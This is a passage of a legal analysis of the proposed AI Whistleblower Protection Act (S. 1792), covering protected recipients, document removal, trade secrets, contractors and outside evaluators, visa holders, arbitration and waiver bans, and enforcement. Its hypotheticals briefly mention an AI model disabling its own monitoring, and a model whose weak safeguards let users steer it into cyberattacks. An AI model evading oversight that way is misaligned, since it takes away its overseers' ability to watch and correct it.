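Sarbanes-Oxley also covers only "Federal" agencies, while S. 1792 omits that word. Read literally, the bill would protect a report to a state attorney general. A company could argue that Congress names state agencies when it means to include them, as in a 2009 law that lists "a State or Federal" agency (reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*). The literal reading seems stronger, because the drafters had the Sarbanes-Oxley wording available and left "Federal" out. Gitau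 and colleagues still want the bill to name state regulators and attorneys general.

The bill does not create an office to receive reports, although LawAI recommends one for any federal AI whistleblower law. It also does not identify the "appropriate regulatory official". An employee who reported to the wrong regulator would still have protection, since any regulatory agency qualifies, but the report might reach someone with no AI expertise and no power to act.

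The list of recipients does not include journalists, the public, campaign groups, outside researchers or other companies. An OpenAI employee who had warned Hugging Face directly that its systems were at risk would have had no protection for doing so, even though Hugging Face was the party best able to protect itself.

Courts are unlikely to extend the Act's protection to disclosures to the press. In 2007, Boeing dismissed two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, who had complained to managers and then given a Seattle newspaper internal information about the company's auditing practices. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected them because a newspaper article might "cause information to be provided" to Congress or regulators. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Tides v. The Boeing Co.* (2011) because it would protect disclosures to almost anyone.

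The court contrasted Sarbanes-Oxley with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects "any disclosure" by federal employees, including disclosures to the press. S. 1792 has a list like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley and lacks even the phrase the auditors relied on. The Ninth Circuit also hears federal appeals from California, where most of the leading AI developers are headquartered.

### "Lawful act" and the removal of documents

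Like Sarbanes-Oxley, S. 1792 prohibits retaliation for a "lawful act" of reporting. Neither defines the phrase. Employers have used it against workers who copied confidential files to support their reports, although copying files is often the only way to make a technical allegation credible.

Matthew Vannoy, who administered expense claims at the chemical company Celanese, sent confidential company files to his personal email account, including some that contained other employees' Social Security numbers. Celanese fired him, and a Labor Department judge dismissed his Sarbanes-Oxley complaint because he had broken company policy and his confidentiality agreement. The department's review board revived the case, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *DOL Administrative Review Board Ruling Raises Questions* (2011). The board noted that nobody had brought charges against Vannoy and ordered a hearing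 on whether he had transferred the files lawfully. Seyfarth complained that the board had not explained what "lawful" meant.

After that hearing, another judge held that Vannoy had not acted unlawfully and that the law protected him for copying and removing the documents, as The Employment Law Group's *Judge* reports. An employee can therefore break a company rule and still act lawfully. Hacking into a restricted system would be much harder to defend.

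How much material an employee takes and how they use it also matter. In a dispute between the bank BofI and a former employee named Erhart, Judge Bashant accepted that whistleblowers often need documents to support their claims and that taking copies can stop an employer from destroying evidence. But this defense might fail if the taking was "vast and indiscriminate", according to the National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud*. It also would not excuse Erhart from his confidentiality agreement if he had passed information to the press, which he denied, according to Money Laundering News' *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017). An AI employee would be safer taking only the evaluation report that shows the danger than taking the whole project folder.

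### Trade secrets and dangers that break no law

Evaluation reports may contain trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because the company keeps it secret. Since 2016, a federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), has given whistleblowers some immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law. It covers a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

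The immunity's wording does not cover a report of a lawful danger. S. 1792 would not change this merely by calling a neglected danger an "AI violation", because the bill prohibits companies from punishing people who report the neglect without prohibiting the neglect itself. LawAI also reads the immunity as covering only information about violations of law.

An employee who gave a regulator secret test results about a lawful but dangerous model could therefore keep their job but still face a claim for disclosing trade secrets. The employer might also argue that the disclosure was not a "lawful act". If that argument succeeded, the employee would lose protection against dismissal too.

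The employee would have good answers. The main criminal offense of trade secret theft requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, which a person reporting a danger to a regulator normally lacks. A court might also decide that Congress must have regarded reports of danger to regulators as lawful, since it protected them. And many employees could suspect an actual violation of law, such as a false statement to investors about safety testing, in which case the immunity would then be available.

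None of this gives employees the certainty of an express immunity. Until Congress extends section 1833(b) to the dangers the bill covers, a cautious lawyer would advise employees to describe the danger to the regulator without revealing technical secrets. Reports inside the company are much less of a problem because the secret does not reach an outsider.

### Proposals to protect more conduct

Gitau and colleagues also propose covering violations of state AI laws. California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have passed or considered such laws while Congress has moved slowly. Under the bill's current text, a researcher who reported only that a company was ignoring California's requirements for safety frameworks would not be reporting an AI violation. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not distinguish between federal and state law.

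They acknowledge that the change would add legal complications. The federal Labor Department might have to interpret a new state law before the state's own courts had, and companies would face different federal liability in different states. Many employees would also gain little, because California's general whistleblower statute already protects workers who report violations of any federal, state or local law to the government or within their company. The change would help most in states that regulate AI but protect whistleblowers poorly.

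Another proposal would protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. Federal employees already have a similar right. Under S. 1792, an engineer who silently refused to falsify a report to a federal agency would have no protection, because she would not have given anyone information. If she told her manager why she was refusing, her explanation could qualify as a protected disclosure.

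The case against a right to refuse is that a mistaken refusal, unlike a mistaken report, can stop legitimate work. The proposal also would not protect an engineer who refused to release a dangerous model when the release was legal. Gitau and colleagues separately propose protecting workers who help a coworker make a report, because the bill currently covers help with official investigations but not with drafting the first letter.

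The most far-reaching proposal from Gitau and colleagues would protect workers who go to the press. Workers could do so if earlier reports had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, or if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious or that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues call direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, but this is true at most of private employees, since Chambers, a federal employee, won protection for a statement to a newspaper.

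Details of a powerful AI system are harder to publish safely than a federal employee's comments about police patrols. LawAI warns that publishing information about dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them. Publication also permanently destroys a trade secret, even if the employee turns out to be wrong.

The proposed conditions reduce these risks, but an employee who distrusted the authorities could use the exception for futile reports quite early. A narrower rule could protect public warnings that a danger exists, but not instructions or technical details that would help someone cause it. Without any such rule, an employee whose report sits unread at an agency has no protected way to tell the public.

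### Four reports under the current text

An engineer might tell her manager that an old chatbot in the company's office software is showing customers one another's files. This is probably not an AI security vulnerability, because the model is not state of the art and nobody is acquiring it. If the files include medical records and she reasonably believes that the leak breaks federal privacy law, she is reporting an AI violation, and her manager is a protected recipient. If the files are holiday photographs, she may have to point to a different federal law, such as one against deceiving consumers.

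Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that users could manipulate its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks on infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model. An employee who sent the results to a federal agency would have a strong claim to protection, because the danger is severe and tied to a particular model, and the employee has good reason to think the company's response is inadequate. The company's public statements may also amount to a suspected violation of law, which would help the employee justify disclosing any trade secrets in the results.

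The bill probably would not protect a researcher who writes to her senator that the AI industry is heading toward machines nobody can control. A senator is a protected recipient, but the letter identifies no particular system and no harm likely to occur soon. Her position would be considerably stronger if she attached records of a current model disabling its own monitoring and showed that managers had seen them and still planned to give the model more access.

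An employee might tell California's attorney general that their company has stopped following the safety framework that state law requires it to publish. The attorney general probably counts as a law enforcement agency under the bill, but a breach of state law alone is not an AI violation. The employee would need to connect the lapse to a federal offense or a specific danger, or else rely on California's own whistleblower statutes.

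## Whom the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects

To be protected, a worker must be a "covered individual" and meet the bill's conditions on what is reported and to whom. The bill restrains only an "employer". In the text Congress published in May 2025, covered individuals include current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is any person or organization engaged in commerce that "pays any compensation" to a covered individual for work.

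Both definitions therefore depend on who pays the worker. This makes them easy to apply to people on a company's own payroll, but much harder to apply to people who work on its models but are paid by someone else.

### Employers of any size, in any industry

The bill sets no minimum number of employees, and an employer does not have to develop AI to be covered. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and a start-up with three employees would both be covered on the same terms as OpenAI. A nurse who tells a regulator that her hospital is ignoring the model's dangerous errors would have the same protection as an engineer who helped build it.

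It is less clear whether a worker could bring a claim against an individual manager. The bill's definition of "employer" includes officers and employees only if they pay the worker. Managers rarely pay salaries personally, so a fired engineer's claim would normally be against the company alone. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no such condition and directly prohibits officers and employees of the companies it covers from retaliating.

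### Former staff and retaliation after employment

Older whistleblower laws often protect an "employee" without specifying whether that includes former employees. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the department ruled in 1980 that former workers were not protected under laws on nuclear safety and drinking water. It reversed that position in 1986, in the case of an electrician who said that the engineering company Bechtel had refused to rehire him because he had complained to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1997 the Supreme Court interpreted a civil rights law to protect former employees as well, allowing one to sue Shell over an allegedly retaliatory bad reference.

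S. 1792 names former staff, so AI workers would not have to argue again over whether people who have left a company are covered. A researcher could resign in March, speak to a Senate committee in June and still be protected.

A company can still hurt people who have left by blacklisting them, which the bill expressly prohibits, by giving them bad references, or by threatening their shares, as OpenAI did. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Former engineers may therefore have most of their savings in company shares.

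The bill prohibits discrimination in the terms and conditions of "post-employment", which it does not define. This seems to cover excluding a former engineer from a share sale because she spoke to a regulator. It may also cover pressure to sign a restrictive agreement, even without the bill's separate rules on contracts. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that nuclear safety law protected a former employee whose old employer had offered him a settlement containing an improper gag clause.

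An unkind remark is not enough by itself to support a complaint. In 1996, the Labor Department's review board dismissed a former worker's complaint against Florida Power & Light, which had made unflattering statements about him in a reply to its regulator, because he had not alleged that the statements affected his employment.

The bill offers weaker protection against prospective employers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a landfill manager could not use nuclear safety law against a company that had declined to hire him, allegedly because of his earlier reports, since a job applicant is not an employee. S. 1792 does not mention applicants, so a second laboratory that rejected a researcher for reporting the first could make the same argument. The researcher could still bring a claim against the first laboratory if it had blacklisted them.

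### Four people who report the same lie

Suppose four people learn that a developer has told a federal agency that its new model passed a safety test when it failed. Each of them tells a manager at the developer, who locks them out of the building.

The salaried researcher has the simplest case. The developer pays her, the manager is her supervisor, and the lockout is a suspension.

A whistleblower's case becomes harder to win if the developer consists of several companies. Sarbanes-Oxley had this problem in its early years. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. In 2010 Congress extended the law to subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's consolidated accounts.

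S. 1792 mostly avoids this problem, because whichever company pays the researcher is her employer. But OpenAI held its employees' equity through a separate company. If such a company cancelled the researcher's shares, it could argue that she had never worked for it. She would then have to show that her employer had used that company to retaliate against her "indirectly", which the bill also prohibits.

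The second person is a freelance red-teamer whom the developer pays directly to attack a model and expose its flaws. Under laws that protect only employees, whether she qualified could depend on how much the developer controlled the way she worked. If she chose her own hours and tools, she might not. S. 1792 expressly covers independent contractors, so the developer's degree of control would no longer matter.

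A red-teamer's protection might still depend on whether she invoices through her own company. In *Demski*, a nuclear case, the sole owner of a firm that supplied workers to a power plant reported safety problems, and the plant cancelled her contract. The Labor Department and a federal appeals court both held that she was not an employee. The department's review board questioned that ruling in 2012 because a person could lose protection by returning the next day to do identical work as the head of a company. S. 1792 would protect such an owner only if a court treated her, rather than her firm, as the contractor whom the developer pays, so signing the contract in her own name would be safer.

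The third person works for a staffing firm, which pays her wages and charges the developer for her time. The firm is clearly her employer, but the developer may not be. This affects her report as well as her remedy. The bill protects an internal report only if it is made to someone at "the employer of the covered individual", so a warning to the developer's manager might not count, even though he directs her work every day. She would be safer telling a government agency or her boss at the staffing firm.

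If she had reported to an agency, the developer might have asked the firm to remove her. If the firm knew why and complied, it would be retaliating. If the developer gave no reason, the firm could say her report was not why it removed her, and the developer could say it was not her employer.

She could argue that she was really the developer's employee. In 1983, the Labor Department accepted a similar argument from a nuclear worker paid by an agency, because the agency's client had helped select him, supervised him daily and alone decided to end his job. But unlike the nuclear law, S. 1792 defines an employer by who pays the worker.

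### Evaluators from outside institutes

The fourth person works for a research institute that has an unpaid partnership with the developer to test the model before release. Such evaluators may see a developer report only the favorable results, set up a test so that it understates what a model can do, or release a system despite serious warnings. Gitau and colleagues argue that on a plain reading the bill does not protect these evaluators against the developer, because they are neither its employees nor its contractors.

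The bill protects the evaluator against the institute that pays her, so she could bring a claim if it fired her to please the developer. But it does not cover actions by the developer itself, such as ending her access to the model or warning other laboratories not to work with her. A fee from the developer to the institute would not obviously close this gap, because the evaluator would not be the one receiving the money.

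The evaluator has a better argument under the bill's wording than Gitau and colleagues suggest. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays "a covered individual", without requiring that this be the same person who suffers the retaliation. The developer pays its own staff, so it is an employer. The evaluator is an employee of her institute, so she is a covered individual. The main prohibition provides that "no employer" may discriminate against "a covered individual". The clause on internal reports, by contrast, refers to "the employer of the covered individual", which suggests that the drafters could specify the relationship when they wanted to.

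The Labor Department interpreted nuclear safety law similarly in 1989. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had allegedly cancelled a contract because the contractor's workers disclosed safety problems, and the workers lost their jobs. The department held that the law protected any employee, regardless of employer.

However, this reading would leave the pay condition in S. 1792 with almost no effect, because nearly every organization pays somebody. The bill also refers to terms of employment and provides for reinstatement and back pay, which a developer can hardly give to someone who never worked for it. A court would therefore probably agree with Gitau and colleagues, though a lawyer could still argue the point.

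A closely similar concern arose in spaceflight. Judy Stephenson, who worked for a NASA contractor, complained that astronauts were being exposed to ethylene oxide and Freon in the space capsule. She alleged that NASA then ordered her employer to bar her from the Johnson Space Center and revoke her access clearance. In *Stephenson v. National Aeronautics & Space Administration* (1997), the U.S. Department of Labor's review board held that a client can be liable if it acts as an employer toward a contractor's worker, even when it "does not directly compensate" her. The board sent the case back for a hearing on the facts.

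The board could reach this result because the Clean Air Act, on which Stephenson relied, does not define "employer". Congress would leave much less room for such a reading by defining the word in terms of pay. Even the board's broader rule has limits. In 2004 the board rejected a claim against outside organizations that had allegedly made false accusations about a government employee to his agency, because they did not control his employment.

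### Precedents for protecting outsiders

Gitau and colleagues rely heavily on *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered whom Sarbanes-Oxley protects. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. Lawson, a senior finance director, alleged that her employer's treatment forced her out after she objected to accounting that she believed overstated the funds' expenses. Zang, a portfolio manager, alleged that his employer fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The funds came under Sarbanes-Oxley, but like most mutual funds they had no employees, so the law would have protected nobody there if it covered only the funds' own staff.

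The Court held that a public company's contractor may not retaliate against its own employees. Three justices dissented, warning that the ruling could let a babysitter sue a Walmart employee who fired her after she voiced concern that the employee's teenager had committed fraud online, according to SCOTUSblog's *Coverage of SOX whistleblower protection is no longer Up in the Air*. The majority replied that the Labor Department had protected contractors' employees for almost a decade and that nobody had identified any such case unrelated to shareholder fraud. It left the exact limits of the protection to be decided later.

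*Lawson* supports the evaluator less directly than Gitau and colleagues claim. The case concerned retaliation by the worker's own employer, which S. 1792 already prohibits. A developer could also quote *Lawson* against an evaluator, because the Court reasoned that a ban on retaliating against "an employee" ordinarily means the retaliator's own employee, since companies seldom control other companies' workers.

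The history in the opinion helps her more. Enron executives complained about a UBS PaineWebber broker who had advised some Enron employees to sell their shares, and the firm fired him within hours. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took a partner off its Enron team after Enron officials objected to his questions. Outside experts can be best placed to notice wrongdoing, and the client's business gives the client power over them. An institute that depends on a developer for access to unreleased models is in a similar position even if no money changes hands.

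Federal contracting law deals with pressure from the client more explicitly. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's Title 41 (*Public Contracts*) protects employees of contractors and grant recipients. Congress created it in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in 2016. A contractor may not punish a whistleblower even at a government official's request, unless the official has authority to give the order and the contractor has no discretion to refuse. The whistleblower's remedies are against the contractor, but since 2022 the agency may also consider disciplining its own official. The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* section gives defense contractors' workers similar protection.

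Gitau and colleagues would go further by giving evaluators a claim against the developer itself. They would protect any "covered person", including an organization, to whom an employer has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to entities that can influence the person's work under a written contract, whether or not those entities pay the person. The second change is essential because covering more people achieves little while the definition of "employer" still depends on pay.

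The proposal would also protect people who aren't evaluators, such as a business customer trying an unreleased model under an early-access agreement. A developer that ended the trial might then have to prove that it had commercial reasons. Congress could limit the protection to people who receive access in order to test or audit a system, which would cover evaluators without turning ordinary customer disputes into whistleblower cases.

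### Workers on employer-sponsored visas

Many employees of leading AI companies are in the United States on employer-sponsored visas, most commonly the H-1B. If they lose their jobs, they can also lose the right to stay and years of progress toward permanent residence. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill's list of prohibited retaliation does not mention immigration status.

The bill's general wording may still cover some of this conduct. It bars employers from discriminating "in any other manner" in the terms of employment, and a court could well regard visa sponsorship as one of those terms. Timing is the harder problem, because a worker's legal status may lapse before the complaint can reach court. A worker can go to court only if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and reinstatement is of little use to someone who can no longer legally do the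 job.

Gitau and colleagues propose stating expressly that withdrawing or refusing to renew a visa petition in response to a protected disclosure is retaliation. If a worker made a credible showing that such retaliation had ended their status or was about to, the Department of Homeland Security would have to let them stay and work for up to two years, without their first having to win the case. The department could renew this permission while the complaint was pending. Gitau and colleagues describe the POWER Act as a direct precedent, but it is also only a proposal, so it shows how Congress might write such a rule but doesn't show that Congress would accept one.

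The proposal requires documentary evidence of both the disclosure and the employer's later action. This guards against workers filing weak complaints to stay in the country longer when they expect to be laid off. But it could also exclude an honest worker who warned a manager in conversation and kept no record.

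## How the AI Whistleblower Protection Act limits waivers and arbitration

People who join an AI company usually sign a contract, and many sign another when they leave. A company could use either contract to make workers give up their right to sue over retaliation, or to send any dispute to a private arbitrator. Section 3(c) of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would stop most such attempts. Under it, the "rights and remedies" in Section 3 could not be "waived or altered" by contract.

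### Which rights and which documents

The main right in Section 3 is freedom from retaliation for a protected disclosure. The remedies include a complaint to the Labor Department, a later lawsuit with a jury, and compensation for a worker who wins. The waiver ban covers only the rights and remedies in Section 3, so a worker could still sign away rights under other laws that allow it.

The word "altered" makes the ban in S. 1792 stronger than the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which, as reproduced by OSHA, mentions only waivers. Suppose a contract lets workers sue but caps their damages at one month's pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employer could argue that the workers waived nothing because they can still sue. That argument would fail under S. 1792 because the cap alters a remedy.

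Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), these rights cannot be removed by any "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment", or by a condition of work for an independent contractor. The odd phrase "policy form" seems to be copied from Sarbanes-Oxley. The law for employees of federal contractors has a comma between the two words, so it covers both policies and forms. The missing comma should rarely matter, because a policy that workers must follow to keep their jobs is a condition of employment anyway.

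### Why the bill names arbitration

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, and the hearing is usually closed to the public. Courts regularly sent Sarbanes-Oxley cases to arbitration before Congress banned the practice in 2010. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* describes a 2008 case in which Guyden, an employee of the insurer Aetna, wanted a public trial so that investors would learn of accounting problems she said she had found. Her contract kept arbitration confidential and normally let each side question only one non-expert witness before the hearing. A federal appeals court enforced the contract, reasoning that the law existed mainly to compensate workers, not to publicize misconduct.

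Cost can also end a case. Two workers at Affiliated Computer Services told a Labor Department judge that they had already spent $20,000 on their complaints and needed another $7,000 for a lawyer before they could start arbitration. They decided not to go ahead, and the judge dismissed their complaints.

A ban on waiving employees' rights may still allow employers to require arbitration if it does not mention arbitration. James Robertson worked for Intratek, a technology contractor for the Department of Veterans Affairs, and alleged that the company fired him for reporting bribery. The law protecting contractors' employees bans waivers of its "rights and remedies" but does not mention arbitration. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer*, Judge Oldham (2020) held for a federal appeals court that Robertson had to arbitrate. Oldham considered a jury trial only a means of securing those rights and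 remedies, and noted that the Supreme Court expects Congress to be very clear when it overrides the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2022) argued that this was wrong, because "remedy" ordinarily includes the process of seeking redress as well as the money obtained. The department still advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, since no other appeals court had disagreed. Sarbanes-Oxley does not mention mediation, but S. 1792 avoids most of this argument by expressly covering agreements that require arbitration, mediation or "any other alternative dispute resolution process".

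### "Prior to seeking relief"

S. 1792 prohibits agreements that require arbitration "prior to seeking relief under subsection (b)", the part of the bill on complaints and lawsuits. Its ban therefore depends on when the arbitration has to happen, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley bans "predispute" arbitration agreements, meaning those made before the dispute arose.

S. 1792 is stricter than Sarbanes-Oxley when an employee agrees to arbitrate a dispute that has already begun. For example, a fired researcher might sign such an agreement, then change her mind and complain to the Labor Department. Sarbanes-Oxley's arbitration ban would not release her, because she made the agreement after the dispute began. S. 1792 seems to release her, because the agreement would force her to arbitrate before seeking relief. She could still arbitrate voluntarily, but the bill leaves unclear whether she could file a complaint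 after losing.

If she agreed to arbitrate only after filing her complaint, the phrase would no longer apply to her, because she would already have sought relief. A court would probably enforce that agreement much as it would a settlement. The phrase therefore leaves room for arbitration after a dispute arises, but the agreement is safest for the employer if the worker agrees to it after filing.

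The same words could help an employer keep a worker out of court. A standard employment contract might allow complaints to the Labor Department but require arbitration of any claim that would otherwise go to court. The employer could argue that the worker has already sought relief by complaining to the department, so the arbitration does not come first. Intratek took a similar approach with Robertson, using his contract to keep him out of court but not out of the administrative process.

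The worker would have two good answers. First, a lawsuit is one of the ways to seek relief under subsection (b), so the arbitration would still come before it. Second, the bill introduces arbitration with the word "including", which makes it only one example of a prohibited waiver. These answers should succeed, but Robertson's case shows the risk of leaving judges any doubt. Sarbanes-Oxley has a second sentence that invalidates any predispute agreement requiring arbitration of a dispute under that law. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the same sentence to S. 1792.

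### Older contracts and other claims

S. 1792 does not address contracts that workers sign before it becomes law. The same question arose after 2010, and most courts that considered it enforced older arbitration agreements, according to the Department of Labor. They reasoned that Congress had not clearly chosen to override existing agreements. At least two courts disagreed, reasoning that a change of forum did not affect the parties' underlying rights. If courts followed the majority, an AI engineer who signed an arbitration agreement before the bill became law might have to arbitrate, while a colleague who signed one later could go to court. Congress could prevent this by stating that the arbitration ban covers existing agreements.

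Arbitration clauses would also remain valid for unrelated disputes. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that an agreement covering "all disputes" was entirely void because some of those disputes might fall under Sarbanes-Oxley. But in 2014 a court in Puerto Rico refused to send an accounting officer's contract claims to arbitration, because they arose from the same facts as her whistleblower claim and both sides would have had to argue the case twice. An AI whistleblower might therefore have to arbitrate a separate overtime complaint, but could hope to keep a bonus claim in court if it was closely connected to the whistleblower claim.

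### A broad nondisclosure agreement

Suppose an engineer has agreed never to share nonpublic information outside her company. She sends a federal agency test results that show a neglected danger, and the company fires her. Under S. 1792, the company could not use the agreement to justify firing her. Breaking the agreement should not make her report unlawful either, because otherwise any employer could avoid the statute by drafting such a contract.

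It is less certain whether the company could sue her for breach of contract. *De Facto Gag Clauses* (2014) describes employers bringing such claims against people who reported misconduct to the government, which punishes the employee and frightens others. Gitau and colleagues read S. 1792 as preventing a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a protected disclosure. That is the sensible reading, since protection from dismissal does little for someone who owes her former employer damages for the same report. However, the bill prohibits discrimination in the terms of employment and "post-employment", and a company could argue that an ordinary contract claim falls under neither, so an explicit ban on such lawsuits would be safer.

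The rest of the agreement would remain in force, so the engineer could not give the results to a competitor, post them online or send them to a journalist. Even when she reports to an agency, trade-secret law may limit which technical details she can safely include.

### A lifelong promise not to criticize

OpenAI's old exit terms tied vested equity to a promise never to disparage the company. If a former researcher made that promise and then told a Senate committee that her old employer was ignoring a serious danger, S. 1792 would prohibit the company from cancelling her shares in response. If she said the same thing on a podcast, the bill would not protect her, and she would have to rely on state contract law or other labor protections. If she did both, the case would depend on which disclosure led the company to cancel her shares.

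The company could also keep asking people to make the promise. Demanding that every departing employee sign does not punish anyone for reporting, and the waiver ban does not prohibit employers from proposing terms they cannot fully enforce.

### A severance release

In a severance release, a departing worker gives up legal claims against the company in return for money. S. 1792 would prevent the worker from releasing claims about retaliation that has not yet happened. If she signed the release in June and the company blacklisted her in August for a protected disclosure, she could still bring a claim.

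It is less clear whether a worker can waive claims about past retaliation. The waiver ban has no exception for them, so a worker could argue that a right which "may not be waived" cannot be given up even after the retaliation has happened. Schwartz and Stavis (2013), employment lawyers at the firm Skadden, rejected that reading of the nearly identical words in Sarbanes-Oxley. They compared those words with an older ban on waivers in securities law, which courts have read to allow people to release existing claims that they know about, because otherwise nobody could settle a dispute.

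Schwartz and Stavis also relied on a ruling by the Labor Department's review board in a case against the retailer J.C. Penney, but the ruling is weaker support than they suggest. The employee had settled a complaint she had filed and later argued that the waiver ban made settlements illegal. According to the Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2012), the board declined to decide the point because the department's regulations allow settlements and the board has no power to strike down regulations. OSHA had also approved that settlement, whereas no official checks an ordinary severance release.

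A court would probably still uphold a release of a known claim if the worker had signed it freely and received something substantial in return. In *Toscano v. Regions Financial Corporation* (Haikala, 2018), August Toscano, a human resources executive at a bank, had signed a general release and received about $275,000 before deductions. The judge found the release "knowing and voluntary" because it was short, Toscano knew the field, and he had 55 days to consider it and another seven to withdraw. However, she did not dismiss the case on the basis of the release, because the bank might not have paid everything it had promised. Toscano had not brought a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, so the judge did not need to consider that law's ban on waivers.

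Under that test, a junior researcher could much more easily challenge a release that an AI company gave her seven days to sign. A researcher who did not yet know that she had been denied a promotion because of her report could also argue that she had not knowingly released that claim.

OSHA's *Settling a Whistleblower Case* makes a similar distinction between past and future. It allows workers to give up further compensation for retaliation that took place before the settlement, but not the right to provide information to the government, even about violations that happened before they signed.

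### A void clause can still silence people

The main criticism of the waiver ban is that it makes a bad clause unenforceable but doesn't punish the employer for using it, so the employer loses nothing by leaving it in the contract. As Gitau and colleagues point out, the ban helps people who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute. A worker who believes that her contract forbids her to call a regulator may never call, and so never learn from a court that the clause was void.

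OSHA (2022) has warned its investigators that workers may read broad confidentiality or non-disparagement terms as restrictions on reporting. It refuses to approve settlements with such "gag" provisions, but it reviews only settlements of whistleblower complaints, so it does not see the exit agreements of workers who have not filed a complaint.

The SEC has dealt with this problem through Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. The current text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede" direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of clients. According to Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's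 Whistleblower Rule?*, the SEC does not have to prove that the employer meant to impede anyone.

In 2016 the SEC used the rule against BlueLinx, a distributor of building products. About 160 employees had signed severance agreements that waived any reward for reporting to the government, according to Brightmine's *Severance, Confidentiality Agreements Must Not Limit Whistleblower Awards, SEC Orders*. Those who refused risked losing their severance pay. BlueLinx paid a $265,000 penalty and agreed to state in future agreements that employees could report to federal agencies without its approval. That penalty would be small for a leading AI company, but the SEC has since obtained far larger ones under the same rule.

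Gitau and colleagues want to copy the SEC's rule into S. 1792. Under their draft, an employer could not "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity, including by keeping a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that a person could reasonably understand as restricting that activity. The draft is broader than the SEC's rule because it would also protect reports to Congress and to supervisors.

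The draft lacks a clear means of enforcement. Under S. 1792, only workers harmed by a violation of subsection (a), the ban on retaliation, can file complaints. The fines that Gitau and colleagues propose also apply only to that subsection, so employers could break the new rule without penalty if Congress put it anywhere else in the bill. Putting it in subsection (a) would let the Labor Department fine a company for its contract wording before anyone had suffered retaliation.

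### The employers' case for confidentiality

Employers often have legitimate reasons to use confidentiality agreements, as *De Facto Gag Clauses* acknowledges even while criticizing their use against whistleblowers. In AI, these agreements also protect the public. The bill treats the possible theft of advanced models as a danger worth reporting, and a company can hardly prevent theft if its staff may discuss its security arrangements with anyone.

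Companies that pay to settle a dispute also want to know that it is over. Schwartz and Stavis note that employers particularly want releases from departing workers who are known to have made reports. If those releases were unenforceable, companies would have less reason to offer generous severance, and some workers would prefer the money to years of litigation.

Critics of rules like the SEC's object that they can penalize standard wording that has silenced nobody. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) questions how aggressively the SEC enforces Rule 21F-17, and BakerHostetler describes employers surprised by multimillion-dollar fines for what it calls a common oversight. Employers can still be charged when their agreements include an exception for whistleblowing. Barton's *SEC targets separation severance agreements that impede whistleblowers* (2023) reports that the SEC charged Monolith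 Resources even though its agreement expressly preserved the right to file a claim with any government agency, because the agreement took away any reward for doing so.

This problem would matter less under S. 1792, which offers no rewards. An employer could largely satisfy the proposed rule by adding a sentence saying that the agreement does not restrict reports to the government, Congress or a supervisor. The current bill does not require that sentence, so companies could still use contracts that appear to forbid reports the law protects. It also lets them keep secrets from competitors, the press and the public.

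## How the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be enforced

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), a worker who suffers retaliation would have to complain to the Labor Department before going to court. The department would handle her case under the AIR21 procedure. If it had not reached a final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. Congress wrote the procedure for airline workers in a 2000 aviation law known as AIR21, and has since reused it in other whistleblower laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Two House proposals on AI also use it.

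### From complaint to final order

Title 49, section 42121(b) of the U.S. Code contains the procedure. The worker, or someone acting for her, has 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. OSHA currently investigates these complaints. The employer receives written notice of the allegations and the substance of the supporting evidence.

When an airline worker files a retaliation complaint, the Department of Labor also notifies the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety. S. 1792 requires notice only to each person named in the complaint, so no AI regulator would automatically learn of the danger the worker reported. The department would investigate the firing but would not examine the AI model.

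OSHA must dismiss a complaint if the worker does not make a basic case that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. It must also stop if the employer shows at the outset, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Otherwise, OSHA has 60 days to hear from the employer, investigate, and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the worker's complaint.

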